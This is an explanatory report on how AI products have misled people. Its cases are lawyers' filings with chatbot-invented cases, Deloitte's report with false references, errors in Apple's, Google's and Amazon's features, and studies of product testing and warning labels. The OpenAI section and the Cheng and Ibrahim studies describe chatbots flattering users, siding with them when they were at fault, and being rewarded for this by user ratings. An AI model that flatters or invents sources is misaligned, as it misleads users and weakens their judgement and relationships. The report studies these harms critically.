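In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. They later said that their firm's research subscription gave them limited access to the relevant federal cases. Their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist and included invented quotations. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the cases, the two lawyers at first defended them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

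The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to researcher Damien Charlotin's summary in his online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the fine was for the initial error and also for failing to check what they filed and defending it instead of correcting it.

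Charlotin's database listed 1,455 similar decisions in May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. That is about five more a day, although some may be older decisions that Charlotin found later. The database mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore misses errors that nobody noticed, and it can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented material.

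Hicks (2026) of the nonprofit Free Law Project points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. Many of them turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. They may not know that a citation needs checking or where to check it, so the chatbot's polished legal style is more misleading to them than to a professional.

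Professionals still make the same mistake, sometimes without choosing to use a chatbot. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *The Guardian* understood that the case came from an AI response during an internet search, according to an extract in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). Adding generated text to a familiar search engine can make this error easier, because a lawyer who is used to finding real cases there may not notice that the first result is now AI-generated.

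Some specialist legal research tools search a collection of real documents before they write an answer, but they still hallucinate. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), reported hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent for these tools. They can also describe a real case incorrectly.

People can easily misread a legal citation in AI output. Lawyers normally cite a case after finding it, so a citation suggests that somebody has looked the case up. A language model can produce the names, volume and page number simply because they are a likely continuation of the text. Unless the product marks which citations it found in a database, real and invented cases look the same on the screen.

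Developers could easily prevent many of these errors, because software can check automatically whether a case exists. Charlotin has built such a checker, and the Free Law Project offers free tools that do the same. Both therefore have an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but their tools make it harder to excuse a legal product that prints citations without looking them up. Developers of general chatbots have less of an obligation to include a specialist tool, though they could at least warn users when a citation hasn't been verified.

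Lawyers would still have work to do after such a check. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* also lists seven instances of misrepresented case law, and a program that only confirms whether a case exists would not catch a real case cited for something it doesn't say. In a murder appeal in New Mexico, ChatGPT invented police testimony, and the state's highest court fined the lawyer who had used it, as *The Jerusalem Post* reported in *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Exposing that error required comparing the brief with the trial record, not a database of precedents, and that comparison is part of a lawyer's job whoever writes the first draft.

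### A consultancy report with false references

People who receive AI-written work may not know they need to check it. In 2025 Deloitte Australia charged a government department about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report on automated penalties in the welfare system. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited one of his colleagues with a book that did not exist. The report also cited non-existent research and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte had agreed to refund part of the fee.

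In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that the team had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models. Deloitte did not publicly confirm that AI had caused the errors, although invented books and quotations are typical AI errors. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. This may be true, but it suggests that the recommendations did not depend on the false references. A reader who saw pages of footnotes would have taken them as evidence that the recommendations were based on research.

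The software made it easy to produce references that nobody had read, but the consultancy was responsible for checking them. The client was paying for professional judgment and had far less reason to suspect an invented source than the people who had used the tool. Rudge caught the error because he happened to know his colleague's work. Chatbots usually display a notice that their answers may contain mistakes, but readers don't see it when someone copies the text into a report published under a firm's name.

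## Which released features have misled people, and how?

Some features automatically put AI text under a trusted name. Apple's notification summaries appeared under the names of news organisations, Google's AI Overviews appear at the top of its search results, and Amazon's video recaps played over clips from television series. Outsiders found errors in all three, and each company changed or withdrew something in response. The published reports show what appeared on screen, but not how many people believed it.

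### Apple's notification summaries

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, can summarize a stack of unread iPhone notifications from the same app, and tapping the summary shows the original notifications. In December 2024, days after the feature reached the UK, some users of the BBC News app saw a summary that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of a health insurance executive, and he had not shot himself. The rest of the summary, which 9to5Mac reproduced in *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione*, covered news from Syria and South Korea.

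Two more errors followed on a single day in January 2025, according to BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. One summary read "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship", although he had won only his semi-final. Within hours, some BBC Sport users saw "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and the summary seems to have come from a story about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player.

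A reasonable person would have concluded that the BBC had reported these things. The alerts came from the BBC's apps, and heise online noted in *Confusing AI summaries* that the only sign of Apple's involvement was a small icon of an arrow with two lines of text. The other items in the Littler summary were accurate, so a reader who already knew the rest of the day's news would have noticed nothing odd.

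Apple put its own text where people expect the publisher's words. It also used a language model to shorten headlines that editors had already cut, and a further cut can easily remove a word essential to the meaning. Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, described how a *New York Times* headline about an international arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister became "Netanyahu arrested". The blog Pixel Envy, in *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline*, mentioned an anti-vaccine lawyer described as a "vaccine lawyer". The Nadal error needs a different explanation, because the model apparently added a famous name to a story about someone else.

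Apple at first promised only a clearer label. It said in early January that it did not plan to suspend its AI notification summaries, according to Silicon UK's *Apple To Update AI After False Headlines Reported*. But by 16 January, a test version of iOS 18.3, the iPhone's operating system, had suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, as Engadget reported in *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*. For other apps, Apple put the summaries in italics, added a notice that the feature was in beta and might produce unexpected results, and let users turn off an app's summaries from the lock screen.

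The suspension dealt with the most urgent problem, false headlines under the names of news organisations. But Apple suspended summaries by type of app. iClarified's *iOS 18.3 Beta 3 Disables Apple Intelligence Notification Summaries for Select Apps* (2025) reported that the pause covered YouTube but not X, where news organisations also post headlines. Summaries of private messages can also leave out important words. Suppose a babysitter writes "I can come at six unless my train is late again" and the summary reads "Can come at six". Putting the summary in italics would not help the parent much because, as heise online's *iOS 18.3* pointed out, users can't tell from italics alone that a text may contain errors.

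Apple brought back news summaries in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26. Apple said it had improved them, and it added the words "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" to those from news and entertainment apps, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Users could accept or decline summaries for each category of app. The set-up screen had a red warning that "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines", but iDrop News' *AI News Summaries Return in iOS 26 Beta 4* reported no explicit warning after that screen.

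The new label directly addresses the problem of summaries appearing under a publisher's name. Readers see with every news summary that Apple's software generated the wording, whereas they see the warning only once and may soon forget it. The label can't restore a missing word, however, so preventing such errors depends on how much Apple improved the model. When the summaries first returned, heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* still reported strange ones. About a month later, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reported no new controversy. That could mean that Apple's model made fewer serious errors, or that readers had stopped blaming the publisher for them.

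### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are answers that its software generates from relevant web pages and displays with links above the ordinary search results. Soon after Google launched the feature for all US users in May 2024, people began sharing absurd answers. One gave a serious reply to a question about how many rocks a person should eat, and another suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google (2024) explained that hardly any serious web pages discuss eating rocks, so the software had relied on a satirical article republished by a geological software company. The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum. Google said it had since limited the use of satire and users' posts and become better at detecting nonsensical questions. It also said that many of the shared screenshots were fake.

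The health answers that *The Guardian* criticised in January 2026 looked sensible, so they were more dangerous than advice to eat rocks, which most adults would recognise as a mistake. *Google removes some AI summaries after users' health put at risk*, the *Irish Examiner*'s reprint of the *Guardian* article, reports that a search for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" produced a long list of numbers with little context and no allowance for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality.

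Someone with a test result would look for their number in the list. If it fell inside the range, they might conclude that their liver was healthy and skip a follow-up appointment. But the range might not apply to their test, and people with serious liver disease can have normal results, as Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust explained. The list could therefore have reassured someone who was ill even if every number in it was correct.

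A correct number can mislead when the software leaves out the conditions attached to it. This can happen even if, as Google argued in 2024, AI Overviews generally don't make things up because they draw on top search results. A hospital's page on liver tests might explain whom the ranges apply to before it gives them, but a short answer to the literal question can easily drop that explanation. The AI Overview on liver tests also put the list of tests in bold.

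Google's AI Overviews are more persuasive because they appear at the top of the page. Sonali Sharma, a researcher at Stanford University, told *The Guardian* that an answer in that position feels complete and discourages people from looking further. The later article that quotes her, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported that readers saw no disclaimer until they clicked "Show more", and then only at the end, in a smaller and lighter font. Google replied that the overviews themselves often recommend seeking medical attention.

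Google withdrew the overviews for that search and for a similar one about liver function tests. Gizmodo found that short excerpts from ordinary search results had replaced them. But a search for "lft reference range", which abbreviates "liver function test", still brought up an overview. Google wrote in 2024 that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one, but it seems to have done that here. The company declined to discuss individual removals and said it also works on broad improvements.

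Google kept other overviews, on cancer and mental health, that experts had called "completely wrong" and "really dangerous". Google said they linked to well-known, reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. But a link to a good source doesn't correct a wrong sentence above it, especially for a reader who thinks the question is settled. The link may not support the sentence either. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that about one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacks such support.

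Withdrawing every health overview would probably go too far. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) credits AI systems with explaining medicine in plain language and helping people with language or literacy barriers. For blood tests, Google could tell people to use the range printed on their own laboratory report and add that a normal result does not rule out disease. That would address the cause more directly than removing the overviews from two searches.

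Google has changed AI Overviews several more times in 2026. It has made articles more prominent and added users' preferred news outlets to AI results, according to Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search*. Google also agreed in June to attribute and link its sources more clearly, a week before Bonk (2026) published *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*. Maxwell (2026), in *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches*, linked that decision to a ruling by UK regulators.

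In August, some AI Overviews began to expand automatically and push the ordinary results further down, as Schwartz (2026) described in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*. In October, the "AI Overview" label was missing from some desktop results, although it still appeared on phones. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*, suspected a bug. People who saw those results lost the clearest sign that the text was AI-generated.

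Google's search box has also started to act more like a chatbot. Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, described a user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got a reply that seemed to treat it as flirting. Mehta found this borderline funny but warned that it could have serious consequences for people who become emotionally attached to AI.

Users can't turn AI Overviews off. They can select a "Web" filter that shows only text links, but not until they have run a search, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. The same help page states that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place. Few people with a worrying blood test are likely to read that advice before they search.

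### Amazon's video recaps

The stakes were much lower in Amazon's case. In November 2025, the company began testing AI recaps in the US to help Prime Video viewers catch up on a series, according to Advanced Television's *Prime Video scraps inaccurate Fallout AI recap* (2025). The software picked out a season's main plot points and produced a short video with clips and an artificial voice, according to *The Verge*, quoted by FlowingData (2025).

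The recap of *Fallout*, a series set after a nuclear war, placed some flashbacks in 1950s America, though they take place in 2077. It also got a key detail of the last episode wrong. Thurrott reported that, in the recap, the bounty hunter Cooper Howard gives the lead character, Lucy, the choice to "die or join him".

A viewer would reasonably have taken this for an official recap by people who knew the story, because Amazon offered it alongside the series and the pictures were genuine, though the narration was not. The future in *Fallout* looks a lot like 1950s America, which may be why the recap got the date wrong. If so, the clips would have seemed to confirm the error.

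People who want a recap will struggle to catch its errors, because they have forgotten the story or never saw it. The fans who noticed the mistakes probably needed the recap least. Anyone else would have had to watch the episodes to check, which a recap is supposed to save them from doing.

Amazon removed all its AI recaps, including those for other series, shortly before the second season of *Fallout* began on 17 December, as Engadget reported in *Amazon pulls its bad AI video recaps after Fallout fallout*. This stopped the errors, and viewers lost little. But removing every recap may have been more than the problem required, because each season needs only one, and someone who knew the series could have checked it in a few minutes before release.

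Apple has no such option, because its summaries differ from phone to phone, each combining whatever alerts that person has missed. Willison argued that it is irresponsible to leave headlines to a language model without human review. Nobody can review a summary generated on the spot, so by that argument Apple should show the publisher's own headline.

### What the three designs share

| | Apple's summaries | Google's AI Overviews | Amazon's recaps |
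|---|---|---|---|
| **What went missing or wrong** | Words such as "semi-final" and "warrant" | Whom a range applies to, and what a normal result can't rule out | The date of a scene and a character's choice |
| **Trusted name** | The news organisation | Google Search | Prime Video, with genuine clips |
| **Appears without a request** | Yes, after set-up | Yes | No |
| **Way to the original** | Tap to see the notifications | Open the links | Watch the episodes |

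Amazon's recap misled viewers who had to open it themselves, so a feature can mislead people without appearing by default. Showing a feature by default mainly exposes more people to it, but it also reaches people who never chose to rely on AI and may not realise they are doing so.

The original was hard to reach only in Amazon's case. Apple's users could see the real headlines with one tap, but they had no particular reason to. A shortened text that looks complete is more misleading than one that visibly breaks off. When a phone cuts off a long headline, the dots at the end show that something is missing, but nothing about "Netanyahu arrested" suggests that a word is gone.

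Most omissions in a summary are harmless, but it is dangerous to drop words that limit a claim, such as "not", "unless", "alleged" or "in adults", because what remains can be false. These words are easy to lose when space is tight because they are often short and look unimportant next to names and events.

Some AI output misleads people because it appears under a name they already trust. This is the easiest cause to fix when the name belongs to another organization. Apple could separate its own words from the BBC's with one line of text. Google has a harder problem because the trusted name is its own. People learned to rely on Google Search when it mostly linked to pages other people had written, and a small label may not be enough to make them judge Google's own answers differently.

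### The case for keeping the features

The companies can fairly reply that most outputs are useful. Google said in 2024 that AI Overviews had made people more satisfied with their search results and were about as accurate as featured snippets, the web excerpts it already displayed prominently. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reported that Google criticised an outside accuracy test that year for using an old question set that contained wrong answers and for letting one AI model grade another. Those objections are reasonable, but they don't show that the overviews are accurate.

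Google found violations of its content policies in fewer than one in 7 million unique searches that produced an overview. These violations involve harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden content. An ordinary factual mistake may not violate any policy, so readers can learn little from the figure about how often the answers are wrong.

Even when a feature has a high average accuracy, readers can't tell which outputs are wrong. If 99 percent of notification summaries are right, someone who reads 20 a day will see a wrong one about every five days. The summaries may still be worthwhile for busy group chats, which people often wouldn't read otherwise, but they are less so for news headlines, which take only a few seconds to read in full.

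When Apple's phones rewrote BBC news alerts, users saved a little time, but the BBC risked its reputation over mistakes it had not made. Publishers therefore have a fair claim to a say in how phones rewrite their alerts, even if most of the rewrites are accurate.

Outsiders can't weigh these benefits and harms properly because the companies hold most of the evidence. BBC News noted that Apple had not disclosed how many reports of bad summaries it had received. Menczer argues that when AI health guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform. Publishing the complaints and corrections would be a good way to show whether the errors are as rare and minor as the companies suggest.

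## Why do product teams miss these problems before release?

Viewers, readers and journalists found errors in Apple's, Google's and Amazon's features soon after release, although the companies could have tried them first. Teams miss these problems partly because a feature can pass their usual checks and still mislead people. They usually check whether the feature gives good answers to questions they have prepared, then measure whether people like it.

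### Testing the answers without the people

For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, at organisations ranging from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. Twelve began with a "vibe check", trying the system and judging by feel whether it worked. Some tested only the "happy path", where a user asks the expected question in the expected way, and some found it hard to imagine what else people would ask. As Bean and colleagues found with medical questions, a model's test scores can be a poor guide to how well people will do when they use it.

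Automated tests don't fill this gap. One engineer described standard benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for their product. Another team settled on measuring "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's own documents support an answer. Product managers could understand it, and it was the option colleagues "were rejecting the least". But a summary of a patient's records could get a perfect groundedness score and still mislead a nurse by leaving out the patient's allergies.

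Large companies struggle with this too. In research at Microsoft cited by Van der Maden and colleagues, Nahar and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and collected 332 survey responses. They found that only 36.3 percent of teams had proper ways to evaluate their use of language models, and that manual testing took up about three quarters of the effort.

Even when teams watch people use a product, they can disagree about what they saw. One interviewee, who worked on voice control for cars, had people think out loud while using the system. Sometimes it did something only roughly related to the request. The engineers called this a bug, but the user was delighted that the car had done what they wanted. The user may have been right that the result was good enough, or may not have noticed the difference, and a thumbs-up rating wouldn't show which.

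Testers can also miss the same problems their users miss. *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) reports that some junior user experience practitioners, whose job includes studying how people use products, were unfamiliar with hallucinations or saw no need to check AI answers, though their senior colleagues did see the need.

A team can't test every use, so it starts with the ones it is building for. It can then easily blame failures in other uses on the user, and users often blame themselves too. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. One participant thought they had done worse with the more sycophantic one because they had asked it irrelevant or uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternative ideas because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. People who blame their own questions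 are unlikely to report a fault, so the team may never learn of it.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), where OpenAI describes how the update got through its checks. He compared the second post to a good postmortem after an outage.

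The problem began in training, where the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The users' votes probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

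The new model did well on most of OpenAI's prepared tests, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than a few testers' unease and released the model.

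The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

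The episode also shows how a team can focus on malicious users and overlook risks to ordinary ones. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with people who set out to cause harm, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner is neither attacking the system nor obviously misusing it. OpenAI had not made such deeply personal advice a primary focus, and it said that people used ChatGPT for this much more than they had a year earlier.

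By 2 May, OpenAI had restored the earlier model and was adding sycophancy tests to its release checks. It also promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations
- let volunteers try some models before release.

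The first promise matters most because the next problem may be one that no test yet measures. It is also hard for outsiders to verify, since neither post says how bad a result or how strong an objection would have to be to stop a release.

Chatbots generally remained sycophantic after one update was withdrawn. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured sycophancy across 30 decision tasks, using another language model to rate the conversations. Even without instructions to be more sycophantic, the chatbots on average flattered users more than they criticized them and agreed with them more than they challenged them.

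### Why people prefer answers that mislead them

OpenAI's trial users were not unusual. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how sycophantic advice affects people and what they think of it. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average.

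In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received the endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

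Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts adapted from the forum, and the effects on their judgement were larger. A warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference to those effects, so removing the emojis would not have solved the problem. Telling people that an AI had written the advice did not help either. They rated it lower than advice they believed came from a person, but it influenced them just as much.

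Part of the appeal is that such answers let people keep a good opinion of themselves without changing anything. People also mistook agreement for impartiality, often describing the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Its answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and a user who hears only their own side may not notice the omission. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement.

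Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison lacked a neutral chatbot. One chatbot approved and the other disapproved, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody heard the other side of the story, and some participants who felt they were in the right may have been. The experiments also recorded whether people said they would return, not whether they did.

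A follow-up, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), adds a chatbot that presents several perspectives without taking sides. Its main finding, stated in the title, would not show up in ratings of single answers.

Some people recognize flattery from AI. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who attributed it to how companies train models, or to a deliberate decision to keep people engaged. Some stopped using AI for emotional matters. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, participants rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for alternative ideas and for how much it improved their work. They had used both chatbots, but customers usually see only one version of a product and can't compare.

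### How the worse version can win a test

Companies often use an *A/B test* to choose between two versions of a feature. They give each version to a different group of users and compare how the groups respond. Suppose an accounting app answers freelancers' questions about which expenses are tax-deductible. Version A includes the conditions, such as "unless your client has already repaid you". Version B leaves them out and opens with a compliment.

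Each version answers one question from each of 10,000 users. Version A gets 500 answers wrong and version B gets 1,500 wrong. Users discover only one error in ten during the two-week test, because they would learn of most errors only months later, if the tax office asks about them. For simplicity, suppose everyone rates their answer and anyone who discovers an error gives a thumbs-down. Of the other users, 80 percent give version A a thumbs-up and 84 percent give version B a thumbs-up.

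| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 1,500 |
| Errors discovered during the test | 50 | 150 |
| Users who noticed no error | 9,950 | 9,850 |
| Thumbs-up ratings | 7,960 (79.6%) | 8,274 (82.7%) |
| Thumbs-up ratings if users discovered every error | 7,600 (76.0%) | 7,140 (71.4%) |

Version B's approval rate is about three percentage points higher than version A's, though it gives three times as many wrong answers. If users had discovered every error, its rate would have been almost five points lower. If users discover a share *d* of the errors, version A's approval rate is 0.80 × (1 − 0.05*d*) and version B's is 0.84 × (1 − 0.15*d*). The two are equal when *d* is about 0.47, so version B gets the higher rate unless users discover nearly half of the errors.

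Testing more users would only make the team more certain that people prefer version B. Return visits wouldn't reveal the errors either, because someone who hasn't discovered an error has no reason to stay away. But an accountant who checked 200 answers from each version would expect to find about 10 errors in version A and 30 in version B.

Negative ratings can still help a team find faults because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence because it can mean that the answer was right or merely that it was pleasing. An interviewee who worked on legal research told van der Maden and colleagues that an answer can go wrong in very specific ways, and a simple vote doesn't show which.

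A design lead at Atlassian, which makes software for technical teams, recommends tracking how often users correct or redirect the AI. In the company's tool for investigating system outages, frequent corrections meant the output looked plausible but people couldn't use it. Tracking corrections works well when users are engineers who know the system, but among freelancers who don't know tax law, a low correction rate might only mean that nobody noticed the errors.

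### What practitioners say stops them

Besides better measures, teams need someone with the time and authority to act on the results. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs in several countries. The study covered the responsible use of generative AI in general, in products and in everyday work, so its findings are not specific to overreliance.

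The most common obstacle, which 77 percent of respondents reported, was not knowing what "responsibility" looks like in practice. Forty-six percent lacked resources or tools, and 37 percent lacked incentives. One interviewee said many people don't know what to test, or how a product with AI in it might harm anyone. Only 14 percent of respondents had done adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail), and 20 percent had taken none of the listed precautions.

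When ownership is unclear, people can easily assume that someone else has checked. One product manager said a launch involved so many teams and so much bureaucracy that "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Engineers and ethics specialists often think product managers make these decisions, but the managers mostly saw themselves as applying standards set by senior leaders. Differing views of the model add to the confusion. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), based on interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology organisations, found that some practitioners thought of a language model as a tool under clear human control and others as a teammate with some agency of its own, which affected who they thought was accountable for its work.

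Rewards have the same effect. The product manager who had worried about testing also told Smith and colleagues that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff". A person who delays a launch to investigate a possible misreading gives up a visible achievement to prevent a harm that may never come to light. Teams making me-too products and teams making careful ones both see this as a drawback, so good intentions alone are unlikely to change it.

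Even teams that evaluate their products often can't use what they learn. Of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 17 had trouble turning results into improvements. A poor result might come from the model, its instructions, the search for relevant documents or a combination. One team learned from a young Black woman that its chatbot seemed patronising, which nobody on the team had noticed. The team accepted the criticism but couldn't tell from it which part of the system to change.

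Teams sometimes find a problem before release but ship anyway because of a deadline. According to one data scientist, when problems turn up late and without a solution, the response is "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later". The data scientist added that teams end up with known faults that nobody will ever pay to fix.

Senior leaders seem able to change this. In the survey, people whose organisations had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of having done adversarial testing, after Smith and colleagues adjusted for company size and industry. The policy may not have caused the testing, since organisations that already take the subject seriously are likely to have both. But the result fits the interviews, in which product managers said people find it easier to raise concerns when their leaders expect them to.

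### When early release is a good way to learn

Teams can argue that they have to release a feature to find out how people will use it. One researcher told van der Maden and colleagues that she didn't know "what good looks like" until a product was in use. OpenAI likewise said that real use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone. Prepared tests can't cover everything that millions of people will type.

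Atlassian's experience supports this. Its first AI feature for analysing outages offered a likely cause with supporting evidence, which seemed good in theory, but engineers distrusted it almost immediately. It wasn't often wrong, but they couldn't tell when it might be, so they had to search through long logs to make sense of its answers. An accuracy test would not have revealed this underreliance. The team redesigned the feature in response.

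Those engineers could explain what was wrong because they knew the subject and were checking the answers. People could also see ChatGPT's flattery, which helps explain why OpenAI recognised the problem within days. The freelancers using the tax feature can't give such feedback, because an answer that leaves out its conditions still looks complete. A team learns little from an early release about errors that users can't see, unless somebody also checks the answers independently.

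OpenAI's small user trial also involved real use, but its results were misleading. The company could have asked a few thousand volunteers to look for faults, instead of finding them after giving the model to everyone. Early release is easiest to justify when the group is small, its members know they are testing something, and mistakes are easy to undo. A bad recap of a television series is easy to undo, but false reassurance about a liver test may not be.

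The team must also be willing to withdraw the feature if the results are bad. The practitioner whose colleagues had chosen to measure groundedness asked them what they would do about a score of 0.5. The best answer she got was "monitor for trends". When she asked whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product, nobody answered.

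## Do warnings and user training work?

Product teams often respond to misleading outputs by adding a warning, because it is easy to add and doesn't require changing the feature. Most chatbots always display some version of "AI can make mistakes". This warning can prevent an error only if the user notices it, understands it, realizes it applies to the answer they are reading, and acts on it.

Many people never see the warning, because the product hides it, as Google's health answers did, or because someone has copied the answer into another document. People who do see it may not know what kind of mistake to expect, since the same wording could refer to a spelling error or an invented court case.

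The line also looks the same beside right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help users tell which ones to doubt. Regular users may learn to ignore it, as operators do with frequent false alarms (*alarm fatigue*). Even users who take it seriously need a way to check the answer. A tourist can look up a museum's opening hours on its website, but a patient puzzled by a blood test may have to wait weeks for an appointment.

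### Labels that changed opinions but not decisions

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels protect people from flattery. In the experiment, 2,610 people each had an eight-turn conversation with a GPT-4o chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable.

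One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human". A more explicit one warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest added that this behavior had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Both explicit banners made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These effects were small. The largest was a drop of 0.18 standard deviations in how morally trustworthy people thought the chatbot was. If we picked at random one person who saw the banner with that effect and one who saw no banner, the first would report less trust about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the banner did nothing.

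People who saw the explicit banners were about as sure that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, as people who saw no banner. They also felt just as understood and cared for, which may be how the flattery worked on them. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that it is happening to them.

The experiment doesn't quite prove that the labels were useless. The researchers decided in advance that any effect below 0.15 standard deviations was too small to matter. For the strongest banner, they could rule out a gain larger than that in people's willingness to make amends, but not a slightly larger drop in people's belief that they were right. Everyone talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the evidence that flattery had any influence for the labels to reduce comes from earlier experiments, such as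 the one in which Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one.

These labels warned about sycophancy. Warnings about factual errors might work better, because people can look up a date that may be wrong but not who was right in a family quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether warnings about hallucinations have the same weakness.

### Rejecting good advice along with bad

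Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer on questions with right answers. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. People answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time.

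One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a reminder at the end to verify the information and adapt it to the problem. A third saw it with a simple confidence signal, highlighting on words where the model's confidence was low. The fourth read an argument that pointed to the answer without stating it, so they had to work out the last step themselves.

The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions when their first answer had been different.

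| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two columns, from 1.17 to 1.62, and it added little reading time. This is the best result for a plain warning on a chatbot's answers, but it could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues ran several such comparisons, and about one in 25 would produce a result this strong by chance alone. The disclaimer did not improve the ratio for the jars, and none of the three interventions significantly improved people's final answers on either task.

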